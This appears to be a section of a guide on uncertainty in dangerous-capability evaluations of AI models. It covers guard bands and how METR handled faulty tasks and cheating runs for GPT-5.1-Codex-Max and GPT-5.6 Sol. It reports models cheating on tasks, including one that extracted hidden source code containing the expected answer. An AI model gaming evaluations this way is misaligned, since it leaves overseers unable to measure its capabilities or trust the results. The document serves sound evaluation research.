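A guard band reduces the chance of accepting a model that is above the threshold, but raises the chance of failing to accept one that is below it. With the acceptance limit at 59.9%, a model with a true pass rate of 60% would remain undecided about half the time, even though it is 5 points below the threshold. This trade-off may be reasonable if missing a dangerous model is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards.

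The guard band belongs on the other side of the threshold when someone wants to show that a product is good enough. If a buyer requires a pass rate of at least 55%, the acceptance limit is 60.1%, and model A qualifies.

Any margin for caution should be added to the guard band rather than the uncertainty budget. UKAS criticizes the use of "safe" or "conservative" uncertainties because the GUM requires realistic ones. An exaggerated uncertainty may be cautious in a safety decision, but it could also hide a real difference between two models.

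### Faults that make a dangerous model look safe

Crashes, tight limits and missing tools mostly lower scores. Lower scores make a product look worse on a test of a useful skill, so its developer has a reason to investigate, but they make a model look safer on a test of a dangerous capability. An evaluator who counted the 25 crashes as failures and made no corrections would report 57.0%, which is below even the stricter acceptance limit of 59.9%.

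For a safety decision, the evaluator can instead assume the worst and count all 25 lost trials as passes, which gives a corrected score of 64.5%. The other sources of uncertainty contribute 2.0 points, so the chance that the true rate is at least 65% would be about 40%.

Errors in real evaluations can be large enough to matter. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Their search focused partly on tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was better suited to finding faults that lower scores than those that raise them.

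False passes can make a harmless model look dangerous, which may lead to unnecessary restrictions. If someone uses the same test to show that a model is good enough for a job, false passes are more dangerous than false failures.

In November 2025, METR checked for both kinds of error before drawing a safety conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR judged that even a horizon of 20 hours would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was considering.

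METR reviewed many failed runs of an earlier version of the model. Some failures were genuine, but others came from ambiguous instructions or from tasks that assumed tools the agent lacked. METR identified seven faulty tasks and recalculated the result without them. It also used a model to search 385 runs for cheating. This search flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14.

| How METR treated the results | Estimated time horizon |
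|---|---|
| All tasks, cheating counted as failure | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks excluded | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Faulty tasks excluded and cheating counted as success | about 5 h 15 min |

Even under the most generous treatment of these runs, the upper end of the 95% interval was 17.4 hours, so METR's conclusion did not depend on how it handled them. Excluding the faulty tasks lengthened both GPT-5's horizon and the new model's by about 28%, so the comparison between the two hardly changed.

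METR called its check of the faulty tasks "highly biased" because it had investigated only failed runs. The bias was tolerable for this decision because removing only faults that lower scores makes a model look more capable. If the model still falls below a danger threshold after such a check, the conclusion that it is below the threshold is stronger. The same procedure would be unsuitable for showing that a model is good enough to use.

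METR also learned during the evaluation that a bug might have affected the version of the model it was testing, and it based its main results on runs made after that warning. The International Network's guide recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores to detect such problems, although a new model may have no published scores yet.

The choice of statistical model can also shift the estimates. In a March 2026 note on its own method, METR (2026) reported that most reasonable alternatives would lower its recent 50% time horizons. If the published estimates are too high, they err on the side of caution for a safety decision.

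Cheating made a later measurement almost unusable. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
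| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A run in which the model cheated is similar to a lost trial, because nobody knows whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting all such runs as failures and then as successes gives limits for the estimate, but here the limits differ by a factor of more than 20, which is too much uncertainty for any guard band to fix. Discarding the runs instead removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

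METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.
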